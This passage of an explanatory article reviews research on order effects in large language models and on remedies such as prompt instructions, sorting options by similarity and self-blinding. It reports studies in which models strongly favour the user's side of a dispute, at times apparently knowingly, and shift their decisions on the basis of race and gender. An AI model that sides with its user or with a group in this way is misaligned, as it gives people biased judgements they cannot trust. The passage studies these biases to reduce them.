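Telling a model to ignore order is easy but mostly ineffective. When Chu and colleagues added such an instruction, accuracy and consistency changed by less than 0.4 points on every dataset.

In *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, Guo and Vosoughi (2024) tested more specific instructions on 13 models, including GPT-4 and several Llama 2 models. Five tasks required choosing a label from a long list, and three required summarising news articles. Six prompts told the model to focus on the last third of the list, on the middle third or on all parts equally. The researchers classified each result as primacy, recency, a preference for the middle or no effect. Across 624 combinations of prompt, model and task, the category changed as instructed in 69, changed in some other way in 46 and stayed the same in 509.

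Asking the models to analyse all the options before choosing worked better. It reduced the order effect in 39 of the 55 cases the researchers could compare, but increased it in every measurable case for Llama2-13b and Solar-11b. These models are old, but the tests of newer ones described earlier also suggest that reasoning reduces order effects. Instructions about which source to trust remain unreliable. Telling models more firmly to trust a picture over a written description removed little or none of the order effect.

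Wording can also weaken primacy without removing it. In Fitch's tests, primacy was weakest when headings named the kind of source and the two notes were phrased differently, but 10 of the 13 word pairs still showed it.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Exploiting Primacy Effect To Improve Large Language Models*, used primacy instead of removing it. If a model favours early options, putting the options most likely to be correct first should make it more accurate. They used the model's own numerical representations of the words to measure how similar each option was to the question, then sorted the options from most to least similar. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

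On a task with 150 possible labels, sorting the labels raised accuracy from 0.37 to 0.49 for the chat version of Llama-3-8B and from 0.39 to 0.50 for that of Mistral-7B. Always putting the correct label first would have raised accuracy to 0.63 and 0.68. For Llama, sorting put the correct label first only 10% of the time, but it put it in the top ten 34% of the time, whereas a random order would do so 7% of the time.

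Sorting by similarity works when similarity is a good clue to the answer, as when a bank customer writes "I need a new PIN" and the correct label is "Change PIN". But similarity is a poor clue to which of two conflicting trial reports is right. A web page that repeats the user's question would move to the top even if its claim were false, so the method could help a manipulator on contested questions.

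In the published version of their paper, Guo and Vosoughi advise users to keep prompts short, offer two options instead of many where possible, and put crucial information first. The last suggestion doesn't help when users want the model to decide which information is crucial.

### Hiding whose side is whose

Reordering does not stop a model from favoring its user. The model can avoid this by judging a dispute without knowing which party the user is. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this on 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner. Each prompt contained one paragraph from each party, based on the same facts, and asked the model whom it sided with. They created 240 prompts by varying which paragraph the user presented as "my side" and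 which came first.

Labelling a position as the user's instead of the other party's raised the log-odds of the model supporting it by 16.10 nats in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.34 in GPT-4.1. The user effect in the two-by-two design is half of each figure, or 8.05 and 4.67 nats. In an evenly balanced dispute, effects of this size would give the user's side probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.99. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favoured the other party in a minority of them. These figures are averages over the two speaking orders, so they don't measure primacy.

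Instructions did not solve the problem. Christian and Mazor told the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know which party was the user. Qwen's shift toward the user stayed above 11 nats under every instruction. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 nats under most instructions, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced a shift of 5.94 nats against the user.

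The researchers then gave each model a tool for prompting a fresh copy of itself. The models rarely used it in these disputes, and when they did, they often left out necessary information. So the researchers wrote the prompt for the copy, replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side", and showed the copy's verdict to the original model. Qwen followed the verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. The preference for the user became much smaller but did not disappear.

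Both models followed the copy more often when it sided with the user. Qwen followed it 94% of the time when it did and 89% when it didn't, and GPT-4.1's rates were 83% and 76%. (Qwen's two rates can't both be right if its overall rate was 85%, unless the researchers calculated them differently.) Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that the "my side" label still influenced the original model because it was visible when the model gave its final answer. Software could avoid this by using the copy's verdict directly.

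Removing the effect of speaking order as well would require averaging the results of two blinded runs, one in each order. Blinding can also hide relevant facts, such as that the user witnessed the event and the other party did not.

### Why conversations are harder to fix

Documents can often be reordered, but conversation turns usually can't, because replies and corrections, including the model's own, depend on what came before them.

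Alternatively, the user can start a fresh session and paste in only the evidence. This removes the model's earlier answers, the persona it has developed and the opinions the user has expressed. It also removes useful facts, such as an allergy the user mentioned twenty messages ago, unless the user includes them again. The user still needs to present the documents in both orders, because their order can still affect the model's answer.

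Another way to reduce order effects is to restate the dispute neutrally, so that each side's case makes sense on its own. Christian and Mazor's results suggest that this should happen outside the original conversation. In a second experiment, they gave the same two models 65 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. Including race and gender moved the answer by an average of 1.34 nats in Qwen and 3.85 in GPT-4.1, compared with leaving them out.

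The researchers then continued the conversation with a rewritten version that omitted race and gender, and told the models to consider only that text. Consistent preferences for particular groups were no longer statistically detectable, but individual answers moved further from the blinded ones, to distances of 3.81 and 7.25 nats. When the models instead saw the verdict of a copy of themselves that had received only the rewritten version, their answers came closer to the blinded ones than they had been at the start. A restatement therefore seems to work better in a new context, where the model can't read the original.

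A model that restates a whole dispute in one summary may give the first speaker's case more space, just as Gemini's overviews of news articles resembled the first article more than the others. Summarising each speaker's case separately would avoid this, but arguments that answer each other may be less persuasive when separated.

Hiding only the model's earlier answers removes the commitment effect and keeps the rest of the conversation, but it can make the model too easy to persuade. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it gave opposing advice more than twice the proper weight. In longer tasks, the hidden answers may also contain work that the model needs.

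### A test for remedies

A model that always answers "no" passes every swap test, so consistency alone is not enough. Order dependence should fall without any loss of warranted updating, which means changing an answer as much as new evidence justifies. A test should compare the model with and without the remedy on three measures:

- **Order dependence:** how much answers change when the same material appears in different orders, after subtracting the changes between identical runs, as Paruchuri and colleagues did.
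- **Warranted updating:** how far the log-odds move when the prompt gains a strong new report, in each position. A notice marked as a correction should still replace the earlier one wherever it appears.
- **Accuracy:** whether answers are correct as well as consistent, since training on shuffled examples often produced consistent mistakes.

The second measure matters because remedies for related problems have failed it. For example, models that learned to resist users often became less willing to accept good corrections.

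A remedy can shrink the order effect by making a model respond less to all evidence. If it halved the weight the model gives to all evidence in the original drug example, the order effect would fall from 0.549 to 0.275 nats. The model would still give the first report 1.5 times as much weight as the second, and would now underreact to both. A favourable report that should add 1.099 nats would add only 0.549 when it came second. A successful remedy would bring the order effect close to zero while the report still added about 1.099 nats in either position.
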